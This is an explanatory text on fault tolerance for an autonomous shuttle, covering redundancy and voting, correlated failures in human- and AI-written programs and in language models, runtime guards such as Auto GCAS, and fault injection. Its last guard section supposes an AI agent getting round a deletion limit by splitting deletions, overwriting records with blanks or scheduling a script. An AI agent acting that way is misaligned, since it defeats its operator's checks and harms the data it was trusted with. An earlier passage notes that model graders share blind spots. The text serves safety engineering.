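If three copies fail independently, each 1% of the time, a system that takes their majority vote fails only about 0.03% of the time. The voter can fail too, and a voter that fails 0.01% of the time raises the system's total chance of failure by a third, so engineers keep voters simple.

Voting can make a system less reliable than a single unit once each unit is more likely to be broken than working. In *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022) assumed that each computer fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and is never repaired. They found that a system needing two units out of three becomes less reliable than a single unit during its service life, while one needing two out of four does so much later. For the computers alone, this happens after about 6,900 and 14,600 hours respectively. Replacing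 a broken computer within a day keeps the shuttle far from either point.

### Failures that all the copies share

Now suppose that a tenth of each computer's failures come from causes that affect all three at once, such as a common power supply. These *common-cause failures* make the vote fail 0.1% of the time. Voting reduces the remaining, independent failures to about 0.02%, so the total is about 0.12%. Two more computers would nearly eliminate the independent failures, but the total would still be 0.10%.

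| Share of each computer's failures common to all three | Chance that the vote fails | Improvement over one computer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 34 times |
| 1% | 0.04% | 26 times |
| 10% | 0.12% | 8 times |
| 50% | 0.51% | 2 times |
| All | 1% | None |

Julitz and colleagues note that computers for automated driving have higher calculated reliability when all their processors are in one control unit, but are more robust against common causes of failure when the processors are split among several separate units.

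Identical copies protect well against flipped bits, because a particle that strikes one computer's memory does not affect the others. They do not protect against design faults, because three planners with the same wrong braking rate compute the same wrong stopping distance. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which describes a NASA study, explains that physical wear makes hardware copies fail independently, but that this independence cannot be assumed for software. Sensors can also share a weakness. If the brakes lock the wheels on ice, three identical wheel sensors all read zero while the shuttle is still sliding.

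Simple voting also assumes that each computer sends the same value to all the others. Suppose computer A reads the scanner and reports to B and C whether the road is clear, but a fault makes it send "clear" to B and "blocked" to C. When B and C exchange what they received, B cannot determine whether A sent two different values or C passed on the wrong one. Since C could be the faulty one, in which case B should follow A, B acts on "clear". For the same reason, C acts on "blocked".

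A fourth computer, D, solves this. B, C and D exchange the values they received from A and take the majority. If A is faulty, all three vote on the same set of values and reach the same result. If one of the receivers is faulty instead, the other two have A's true value and outvote it. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that tolerating f faults of this kind requires at least 3f + 1 computers, so tolerating two requires seven. Fewer are enough if each computer can sign its messages with a signature that the others cannot forge.

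### Different programs for the same job

To tolerate design faults, engineers can give each unit a different design. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) describes the two classic methods, both from the 1970s. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs run in parallel, and a voter compares their results. In a *recovery block*, one program runs first and an acceptance test checks its result. If the result fails the test, a second program runs, and so on until a result passes or no programs are left.

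N-version programming needs results that a voter can compare, such as a stopping distance. A recovery block needs a good acceptance test and enough time for a second attempt. If the shuttle's planner takes 0.2 s and its replacement takes another 0.2 s, together they use 0.4 s of the half-second that the requirement allows. Either method fails if the programs share a fault, and a recovery block also fails if the test has the same fault as the program.

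The Airbus A320 combines comparison with switching. Each flight-control computer runs two different programs, one that drives the control surfaces and one that checks it. If they disagree, the computer disconnects its output and another takes over. Four computers of two types control the aircraft's pitch. The two types have different processors and manufacturers, and each has its own pair of programs, so there are four different pitch programs. If every computer fails, the pilots have a limited manual backup.

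The system that controls rail traffic at Rome's Termini station takes a majority vote among three computers. Different teams wrote the computers' programs in different languages. If one computer disagrees with the other two, a separate device cuts power to that computer's transmitter, and the remaining two must then agree.

Design diversity is expensive. Powell and colleagues cite an added development cost of 42% to 71% for one system in service, excluding the requirements, which the teams write only once. A cheaper method, *data diversity*, runs the same program on slightly altered inputs. It can avoid a fault that only a few exact values activate, but it would not correct the wrong braking rate.

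### The Knight and Leveson experiment

If two programs each fail once in 10,000 inputs and do so independently, they fail together once in 100 million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently, and reported the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Without discussing it, 27 students at two universities each wrote a version of the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program.

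Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while their statistics imply about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and some of these shared faults were subtle mistakes in mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification,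 which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. They argued that the programming problem was small, that the student programmers had followed no common development standard and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance.

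Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their programs had lower failure rates than any their critics had published. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can cause failures on the same input. The NASA study had measured joint failures among 20 versions, developed by a process much like the critics' own, and also rejected independence.

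Both sides could cite the same data. Knight and Leveson reported that, in a million tests, a single version failed about 700 times on average and a group of three about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that a group of three would have failed about once. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 17, but anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of about 40.

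Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently, but they did not conclude that the technique was useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify that assumption for the strictest reliability targets.

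### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

AI coding agents have removed much of the work of writing extra versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents built on 23 models and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

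Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have failed an average of about 416 times each, on nearly all of the 429 tests where any group could fail. A large set of programs evidently failed on almost the same inputs, so a group failed only if at least two of its members came from that set. Choosing a good group is difficult without a reference program to show which programs belong in it.

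Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 12 models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt on 224 programming problems. They compared the improvement from voting among programs with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the expected improvement and groups of five achieved 44%, but groups written by a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt. A shuttle team that asked one model for three versions in three languages would therefore get less protection than it might expect from how different the code looked.

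### Robot planners with two models of the world

Voting does not work for planners, because two good planners can produce very different plans. The shuttle might pass a parked van or wait behind it, and either could be correct. The LAAS group therefore used something closer to recovery blocks. Powell and colleagues describe a coordinator called FTplan, which manages two planners with different models of the robot's actions and surroundings. When it detects an error, it switches to the other planner. If both fail in a row from the same starting situation, it reports that the mission has failed so the robot can go to a safe state.

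The design has four ways of detecting errors:

- A watchdog timer catches a search that takes too long.
- A plan analyser checks a plan before the robot carries it out.
- A plan failure detector notices when an action fails.
- A goal checker verifies that the robot has actually achieved its goals.

The prototype had all of these except the plan analyser, which was still a research problem.

The experiments used a simulated planetary rover that had to photograph rocks, send data to an orbiter at set times and return to its starting point. The first model had already worked on real robots and described positions by coordinates. The second was new and used named places. The researchers injected 28 faults into the first model, one at a time. They tested each fault in 48 runs, repeating four missions three times in each of four sets of obstacles, and compared the results with those of a rover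 that had only the faulty first model.

The second planner reduced failed missions by 41% in the three easier sets of obstacles. With the hardest set included, the reduction was 29%, partly because even a fault-free planner often found no solution in that set. *Fault tolerant planning*, a later article on the work, reports no significant impact on performance. The second planner takes little computing time because it runs only when the first has failed, but somebody still has to write and maintain a second model.

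The rover with two planners still did worse than a rover with a single fault-free model. Without the plan analyser, it detected a bad plan only when the plan failed, and by then it might have missed its chance to contact the orbiter. The analyser would be the most important of the four detectors for a shuttle, which can hit somebody while carrying out a bad plan.

The experiment also favoured diversity because all the injected faults were in the first model, so the two models never shared one. Switching planners would not help against a gap that both models had.

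### Language models that make the same mistakes

Learned components may share mistakes because they learn from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another collection. Across all pairs of models, when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first collection and 42% in the second. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. Errors were also strongly correlated in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well the CV matched the vacancy in 1,800 combinations of the two.

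Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also shared a larger proportion of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Better models can still fail together less often overall because they make fewer mistakes, but a second model corrects a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

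Part of this agreement comes from the test rather than from similarities between the models. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would agree on them more often than by chance. The answer key can also be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer to one question, and 36 of them agreed on six more. Flaws in the test explained such agreement.

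Measuring agreement among wrong answers also leaves out how often the models are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes this point about its main measure, which considers only questions that every model in a group gets wrong. To find out whether a group gives more correct answers, one has to score its votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) did this for 15 models on legal questions, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) did it for 17 models on questions about images.

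| Task | Best single model | Vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |
| Questions about images | 86.3% | 86.7% | 95.1% |

In both cases, at least one model had the right answer to nearly every question, but when the best model was wrong, the vote was rarely right. On the legal questions, models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 2.5% of the image questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. *Hidden Clones* attributes these errors to models of one family, which supplied five of the 17 votes and tended to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes only partly explain why voting helped so little, because a vote that counts weak models equally can be less accurate than the best model even if the models' errors are independent.

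Using one model to check another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the answer as correct. If the shuttle company used a second language model to review its agent's map changes, the reviewer might misread an ambiguous work order just as the agent did.

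### When a second source adds independence

A second source of information helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Low sun can blind the shuttle's camera, but a laser scanner supplies its own light. When the wheels lock on ice, wheel sensors misread the shuttle's speed, but a radar that measures speed over the ground still works. Different sensors can still share causes of failure. Thick fog hampers both the camera and the laser scanner, a broken cable can disable both if it powers both, and mud can cover both if they sit side by side on the bumper.

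Different types of sensor can still fail together if the software that interprets their data shares a flaw. Suppose a team trains one network on camera images and another on laser scans, but labels both sets from the same list of road users. If the list leaves out overturned lorries, both networks may fail to detect one. A simple program that stops the vehicle for any large object in the laser scan does not depend on that list, so in this case it adds more protection than a second network would.

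The team can measure how much a second source adds by checking how often it works when the first one fails. Suppose each of two pedestrian detectors misses 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, the pair misses only 0.01%. But if the second also misses 40% of the pedestrians that the first misses, the pair misses 0.4%, so adding the second detector cuts the shuttle's misses by a factor of 2.5 instead of 100.

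By the 3/p rule, the second detector must catch all of about 300 pedestrians that the first missed for the team to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses less than 1% of such pedestrians. If the first detector misses 1% of pedestrians, the team needs recordings of about 30,000 pedestrians to collect those 300 misses. The labels must come from a source other than the two detectors, because otherwise the count would omit pedestrians that both miss.

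## A simple guard around a complex decision-maker

A program that stops the shuttle for any large object in the laser scan is tiny compared with the planner and the networks it overrides. Engineers can therefore leave the complex component unproven and pair it with a *guard* that blocks unsafe actions or takes control, and is small enough to check thoroughly. The planner may then contain undiscovered faults, as long as the guard stops them from causing harm.

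### From railway signals to aircraft

Lussier and colleagues describe an early form of guard, the *safety bag*. It intercepts the actions that users or other components request and rejects any that would break its safety rules. The classic example is ELEKTRA, a railway interlocking that Alcatel Austria began developing in 1985 and first entered service in 1989. An interlocking controls points and signals so that trains never get conflicting routes. In ELEKTRA, one channel works out the commands and a separately designed channel checks them. An early prototype of the checker needed only 100 to 200 rules. The LAAS group gave its robots a similar component, which compares each request with the robot's current state and with conditions that the developers wrote in advance.

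On a railway, rejecting a request is usually enough, because the signal stays red and the train waits. A moving shuttle would keep moving, so its guard also needs a way to stop it.

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when safety is threatened. One early use was upgrading control software while the system was running, since the verified controller could recover from a bad upgrade.

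Aerospace engineers now call the general approach *run-time assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the main controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a human pilot, because the guard's design does not depend on how that controller works. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. It also covers off-the-shelf functions that were not developed to aerospace standards.

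The main advantage is that evidence about the guard remains valid when the planner changes. Suppose the planner gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the guard fails to stop one in 1,000 of them. If these failures are independent, the shuttle fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, which is its target. By the 3/p rule, the team could support the planner's figure with 30,000 failure-free hours, which 1,000 shuttles drive in 30 hours. About 3,000 successful tests would support the guard's figure. Testing the whole shuttle directly would take 30 million hours. After a monthly update to the planner, the team would repeat the 30 hours of driving but not the guard tests.

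This calculation assumes that the planner and the guard fail independently, but fog can make both fail at once. The planner also has to be fairly good on its own, because if it gave a dangerous command every hour, the same guard would let one through every 1,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present run-time assurance as an addition to confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it.

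### The safe set and the switching rule

A car travelling at 100 mph towards a wall two feet away has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to separate two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state in which the harm has not happened, including this one. The *safe set* contains only the states from which a particular *backup controller* can prevent the harm from then on. For a car, the backup might be full braking. Weaker brakes make the safe set smaller but leave the constraint set unchanged.

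At each check, a guard of the Simplex type does the following:

1. It measures the system's current state.
2. It predicts the state that the planner's command would produce by the next check.
3. It tests whether the backup could still keep the system safe from that predicted state.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it uses the backup's command instead.

If the system starts in the safe set, every command that passes the test keeps it there. When a command fails the test, the system is still in the safe set, so the backup can keep it there. A guard that intervened only after the planner did something visibly wrong could not guarantee that the system stays in the set, because by then the backup might be unable to help.

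Engineers can work out the safe set for a simple system beforehand and store it as a formula. If the system is complex, the guard can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre at every check. The simulated path must avoid the harm and end in a state the system can maintain, such as a shuttle staying parked or an aircraft flying in circles. Longer simulations are less reliable because errors in the model and the measurements build up along the path.

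With simulation, even the backup controller can be unproven. The guard keeps a path the backup proposes only if it passes the simulated test. If the backup later fails to find a new path, the system follows the last one that passed. Spieker and colleagues provide a similar reserve by calculating a fail-safe path along with each driving plan.

The designers must also decide when the planner gets control back. If it regains control as soon as its commands pass the test, the shuttle may alternate between driving and hard braking several times a second. A *latched* guard avoids this by keeping control until a further condition is met, such as the shuttle coming to a stop.

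### Braking before 15.5 metres

Suppose 0.3 s passes between the guard's decision and the moment the shuttle's brakes engage. At 10 m/s the shuttle covers 3 m in that time and then needs 12.5 m to stop. In general, a shuttle with speed v, delay t and braking rate a needs a clear distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a).

The guard must therefore act before the clear distance falls below 15.5 m. If it checks ten times a second, the shuttle moves 1 m between checks, so a guard that waited for a reading below 15.5 m could brake up to a metre too late. It has to brake at any reading below 16.5 m.

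The test depends on the command as well as the distance. At 8 m/s with 11.5 m clear, the guard would let the planner hold speed, which requires 11.2 m. It would reject a command to accelerate at 2 m/s², which requires 11.7 m because the shuttle would be slightly faster and closer by the next check.

Now suppose the distance sensor overstates every distance by 5 m. When it reports 15.5 m, the obstacle is 10.5 m away. The shuttle travels 3 m before the brakes engage and hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. The guard followed its rule, and the proof of the rule is still correct, but the shuttle was already outside the safe set when the guard acted. If the planner uses the same sensor, its distances are wrong by the same 5 m, so the guard adds no protection against this fault.

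If the team can show that the error never exceeds 5 m, it can restore the guarantee by adding 5 m to the threshold. It can make similar allowances for its other assumptions.

| Assumption at 10 m/s | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|
| Dry road, exact sensor, stationary obstacle, continuous checks | 15.5 m |
| Checks every 0.1 s | 16.5 m |
| Sensor may overstate the distance by 5 m | 20.5 m |
| Wet leaves reduce braking to 2.5 m/s² | 23 m |
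| A cyclist approaches at 5 m/s | 29.5 m |
| All four complications together | 51 m |

A shuttle that always allowed for the last row would rarely reach 10 m/s on a busy street. The team can instead measure the conditions and adjust the threshold, for example by testing the brakes gently when leaves are on the road. Each measurement makes the guard less restrictive, but it also adds another part that can fail.

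### The F-16's automatic pull-up

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

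Auto GCAS is a guard around a human pilot. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over. The F-16 version has a single recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, which pilots know from training.

*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the Air Force's magazine, reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 development test flights without a failure. If those tests resembled real emergencies, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one recovery in 550 fails. This bound does not cover emergencies in which the system does not activate. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL), attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that the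 system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service. These saves happened in real emergencies, so they are stronger evidence of the guard's usefulness than tests are. They do not give its failure rate, because a list of saves leaves out any crashes the system should have prevented.

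Even so, Auto GCAS met "fierce resistance" from pilots, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up could ruin an attack or endanger the aircraft. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The developers therefore made doing no harm their first requirement, not interfering their second, and preventing collisions only their third.

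In 1995, researchers defined interference by having pilots dive towards the ground and begin an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They derived from these flights that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off.

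Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or refuelling, or when a system it depends on has failed. Without the last exclusion, a navigation fault could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. These exclusions prevent the guard from causing a crash but leave the pilot unprotected at those times.

The shuttle's passengers can't switch off the guard, but its operator could loosen it if it stops the service too often. The team can avoid some unnecessary interventions by designing the planner and the guard together. Suppose the planner brakes gently, at 2.9 m/s², to stop right at an obstacle. When the shuttle has slowed to about 8 m/s, the guard's test fails and the guard brakes hard, although the planner would have stopped in time. If the planner aims to stop a metre short, the guard never needs to intervene.

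### Guards that share control

An abrupt switch to a backup can be uncomfortable or cause a new hazard. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a guard that takes over gradually. It combines two commands:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at the boundary. If λ were 0.5, the shuttle's planner commanded a steady speed and the backup commanded braking at 4 m/s², the shuttle would brake at 2 m/s².

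In September 2024 the researchers flew this guard on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test the guard had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and in another it had to keep the load between 0.2 and 4 g. All 14 tests met their criteria for success.

The guard limited the commanded load correctly, but the measured load still exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the simple model assumed. The aircraft also bounced slightly when the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, and the guard began to act earlier than necessary. Giving the guard more authority near the limit could reduce the bouncing, but would leave the pilot with less. Fourteen successes in a row support only the weak statistical claim that the guard fails in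 fewer than about one in five such tests.

VISTA can fly under the control of an AI pilot, but a human flew it in these tests. The guard treats a bad command the same way whatever produced it, and a human told to try to exceed the limits may even be a harder test than a well-trained network. But a network can change its commands many times a second, and if it was trained without the guard, it may respond badly when the aircraft stops following its commands. The flights are therefore good evidence for the guard's mechanism but weaker evidence about how a learned controller and a guard behave together.

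Harder and colleagues' driverless race car is closer to that case because software does the driving. The team illustrated its monitors with recordings from real runs and avoided deep learning in them because a network whose workings nobody can inspect could not provide a guarantee. Their work shows that simple checks can run on a fast autonomous vehicle, but it did not include a controlled comparison of crash rates with and without a guard.

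### Height, gestures and open-ended tasks

This kind of guard needs a harm that designers can state simply and sensors can detect reliably, and a backup that is itself safe. Avoiding collisions with the ground meets these conditions unusually well, because the harm is a flight path that meets the terrain, the terrain does not move, and an aircraft can usually escape by climbing.

Streets are less predictable. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) points out that Simplex makes a "closed world assumption" that designers can determine in advance which states the backup can take over from. But a lorry that pulls up close behind the shuttle can make full braking dangerous within a second.

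Suppose a road worker raises a hand. To check whether the shuttle has obeyed, the guard must recognise that the person is a worker, that the gesture means "stop" and that it is meant for the shuttle rather than the digger behind it. This requires much the same learned perception as the planner. The guard would no longer be simple, and it might misread the gesture for the same reason the planner does.

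Designers can reply that the guard should prevent the collision and leave interpreting the gesture to the planner. If the planner mistakes "stop" for "go", the guard still brakes before the shuttle hits anyone the scanner detects. This reply holds for the most serious harm, but the guard does not stop the shuttle from driving onto wet concrete or under a load hanging from a crane, because the road ahead looks clear to the scanner in both cases.

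They can also make the shuttle stop whenever a gesture is unclear. But stopping is the wrong response if a worker is waving it out of the way of an ambulance. Stopping can be risky in places such as tunnels, so Törngren and colleagues want a supervisor that has its own monitoring and planning and can choose among several manoeuvres, such as an emergency stop or pulling over.

Such a supervisor handles more situations but is harder to verify, and if the team keeps adding abilities, they end up building a second driving system. Törngren and colleagues also want the supervisor to avoid sharing causes of failure with the main system and to take over only when necessary. In practice these aims conflict, because a supervisor that perceives the road independently will sometimes intervene when the planner is right, while one that uses the planner's perception will share its errors.

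Using several small guards keeps each one simple, but their backups can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. One experimental design handles the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, and may cross the airspace boundary while avoiding the ground. A combined guard could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it would cost much more to develop.

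Some harms that develop slowly are still easy to state. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends guards from preventing collisions to rejecting commands that would make a mission impossible to complete, for instance by using too much of a limited resource. If the shuttle has enough charge for 10 km, a guard could reject a 6 km trip that ends 5 km from the depot. The guard needs only an accurate map and an accurate battery reading.

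Open-ended software tasks are harder to guard because an agent can cause the same harm in many ways. Suppose the shuttle company's guard blocks any command that deletes more than 50 trip records. The agent can still delete 12,000 records with 240 permitted commands. The designers can fix this by including the running total of deletions in the state that the guard checks. The agent might then overwrite the records with blanks, which does not count as deletion, or write a script that deletes them when another program runs it overnight. The agent could do any of these without intending harm, in a mistaken attempt to tidy the database.

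The best solution is to check a command's effect instead of the command itself. The agent works on a copy of the database, and a small program compares the copy with the original before any change goes live. If more than 50 records have disappeared or lost their contents, the program rejects the whole change, however the agent made it. The backup is also safe, because the original is untouched. Alternatively, the company can limit the agent to a short list of actions whose effects a guard can calculate. This is easier to check, but an agent that can only mark streets as closed cannot handle unexpected problems, and handling them may be why the company wanted an agent.

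Neither reply covers a harm that depends on meaning. The guard can check the agent's claim that a route is running against the timetable, but no short rule will catch an accurate message worded so badly that passengers wait on the wrong side of the road. A second language model might catch it, but nobody can verify that model the way they can verify a 200-rule checker.

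## Testing the fault tolerance and judging the remaining risk

The shuttle's spare computer, checks and guard may go months without acting, so ordinary driving gives little evidence that they work. Even a fleet of 1,000 shuttles, at about 880 faults a year, would take 3.4 years to have 3,000. Engineers can instead cause faults deliberately, a method called *fault injection*. At five minutes a run, 3,000 injections take 250 hours on one simulator.

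### Causing faults on purpose

Engineers first record a reference run without a fault. They then repeat it, introduce one fault at a chosen place and moment, and compare the two runs. The fault may have no effect, or the system may detect it and recover in time, react too late, or do something dangerous without raising an alarm.

| Where the fault goes in | Example in the shuttle | Main weakness of the test |
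|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Aim a neutron beam at the planner's computer, or unplug a cable | Expensive and hard to repeat exactly |
| Memory | Use a program to change the stored speed from 1010 to 1000 | Cannot reach every part of the chip |
| Messages between components | Freeze the camera image, or add 5 m to every distance | Covers only the corruptions somebody thought of |
| Program code | Delete a check, or change the braking rate to 6 m/s² | May not resemble the mistakes programmers make |
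| Simulated surroundings | Switch off every traffic light in the city | Depends on how realistic the simulator is |

The simplest estimate of coverage is the number of faults handled divided by the number injected. If a shuttle handles all 3,000 injected faults, its team can claim at least 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence. This follows from the 3/p rule, which gives the number of injections needed, with none mishandled, to show at that confidence that the system mishandles at most a share p of faults. If the shuttle mishandles one fault, the team needs about 4,700 injections in total to make the same claim.

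A coverage claim based on injected faults holds only if those faults resemble real ones. Suppose 10% of an autonomous shuttle's real faults are plausible wrong values and the rest are lost signals. If the shuttle handles every lost signal and 80% of the wrong values, its coverage is 98%. Lost signals are easier to inject, so the team injects 2,990 of them and only ten wrong values. The shuttle has about one chance in nine of handling all ten. If it does, the team would claim 99.9% coverage, although the shuttle misses 2% of real faults, 20 times as many as the claim allows.

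Injected faults that have no effect can also make coverage look better than it is. If 2,700 of 3,000 flipped bits land in memory that the program never reads again, the shuttle's checks have dealt with only 300 errors, enough to support 99% coverage of errors. The team may count all 3,000 flips toward coverage, but it must then multiply that coverage figure by a fault rate that also includes every flip, not just those that cause errors.

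Software faults are the hardest to imitate because nobody knows which ones remain. In 2006, Durães and Madeira tried to make injected faults more realistic by studying several hundred real faults from open-source programs. A large share fell into a few classes, and many were omissions, such as a missing check. Engineers can inject faults in the same proportions, but the faults that developers found and recorded may differ from the ones they missed.

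The danger from an injected fault depends as much on when it is injected as on what the fault is. In 2019 Jha, Banerjee and colleagues presented DriveFI, a fault-injection tool, and tested it on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. They measured safety as the distance a car has available minus the distance it needs to stop. For the shuttle at full speed with 30 m of clear road, this margin is 17.5 m, and most faults disappear before the margin reaches zero. DriveFI uses a statistical model of the driving software to predict which faults, in which scenes, would reduce the margin to zero. It found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while random injection over several weeks found none.

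A team that had run only the random tests could have claimed very high coverage, perhaps correctly for faults that occur at random moments. The 561 faults show where the software is vulnerable when a fault occurs during a difficult scene, as happens when the scene activates a design fault. They do not give a failure rate, because DriveFI chose them for being dangerous. The shuttle team needs random injections to estimate coverage and targeted ones to find weaknesses.

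Engineers can use the same method to compare recovery mechanisms. In *MAVFI* (2023), Hsiao, Wan and colleagues corrupted data inside the software of simulated drones and measured whether the drones still completed their flights. They tested a small neural network that triggered a recalculation when it detected an abnormal value. In the best simulated setting, it rescued all of the flights that would otherwise have failed, and it added at most 0.0062% to the computing time. However, the corrupted values came from the researchers' own fault model.

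### The A320 and software standard L104

On October 30, 2025, the nose of a JetBlue Airbus A320 dropped without a command while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. Flight 1230, bound from Cancún to Newark, lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people on board, 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary report, as reproduced in *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), a page on the independent research site NTSB Reports.

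The nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened while one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from another, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigators. The ELACs move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft, and switching between them is meant to protect it. JetBlue told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the second ELAC was the cause and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

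Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), limited the vulnerability to one type of computer, the ELAC B, running software standard L104. Earlier ELAC B software did not have the vulnerability, nor did any software for another type, the ELAC E. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command, far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

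Airlines had to return to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight by loading the old software or exchanging the computers. The work took about three hours per aircraft. The alert went out on November 28, and on December 1 Airbus (2025) announced that fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* pointed out that investigators had not reached firm conclusions when the authorities grounded the aircraft.

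Nobody has shown that a particle flipped a bit on Flight 1230. A flipped bit leaves no trace once the computer overwrites it, so the evidence for one comes from ruling out other causes. According to *Single Event Upset*, an account by the Belgian solar-physics centre SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all but radiation. SIDC doubts that the sun was responsible, because no burst of solar protons was under way that day, and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so grounding the aircraft during solar storms would not have eliminated the risk.

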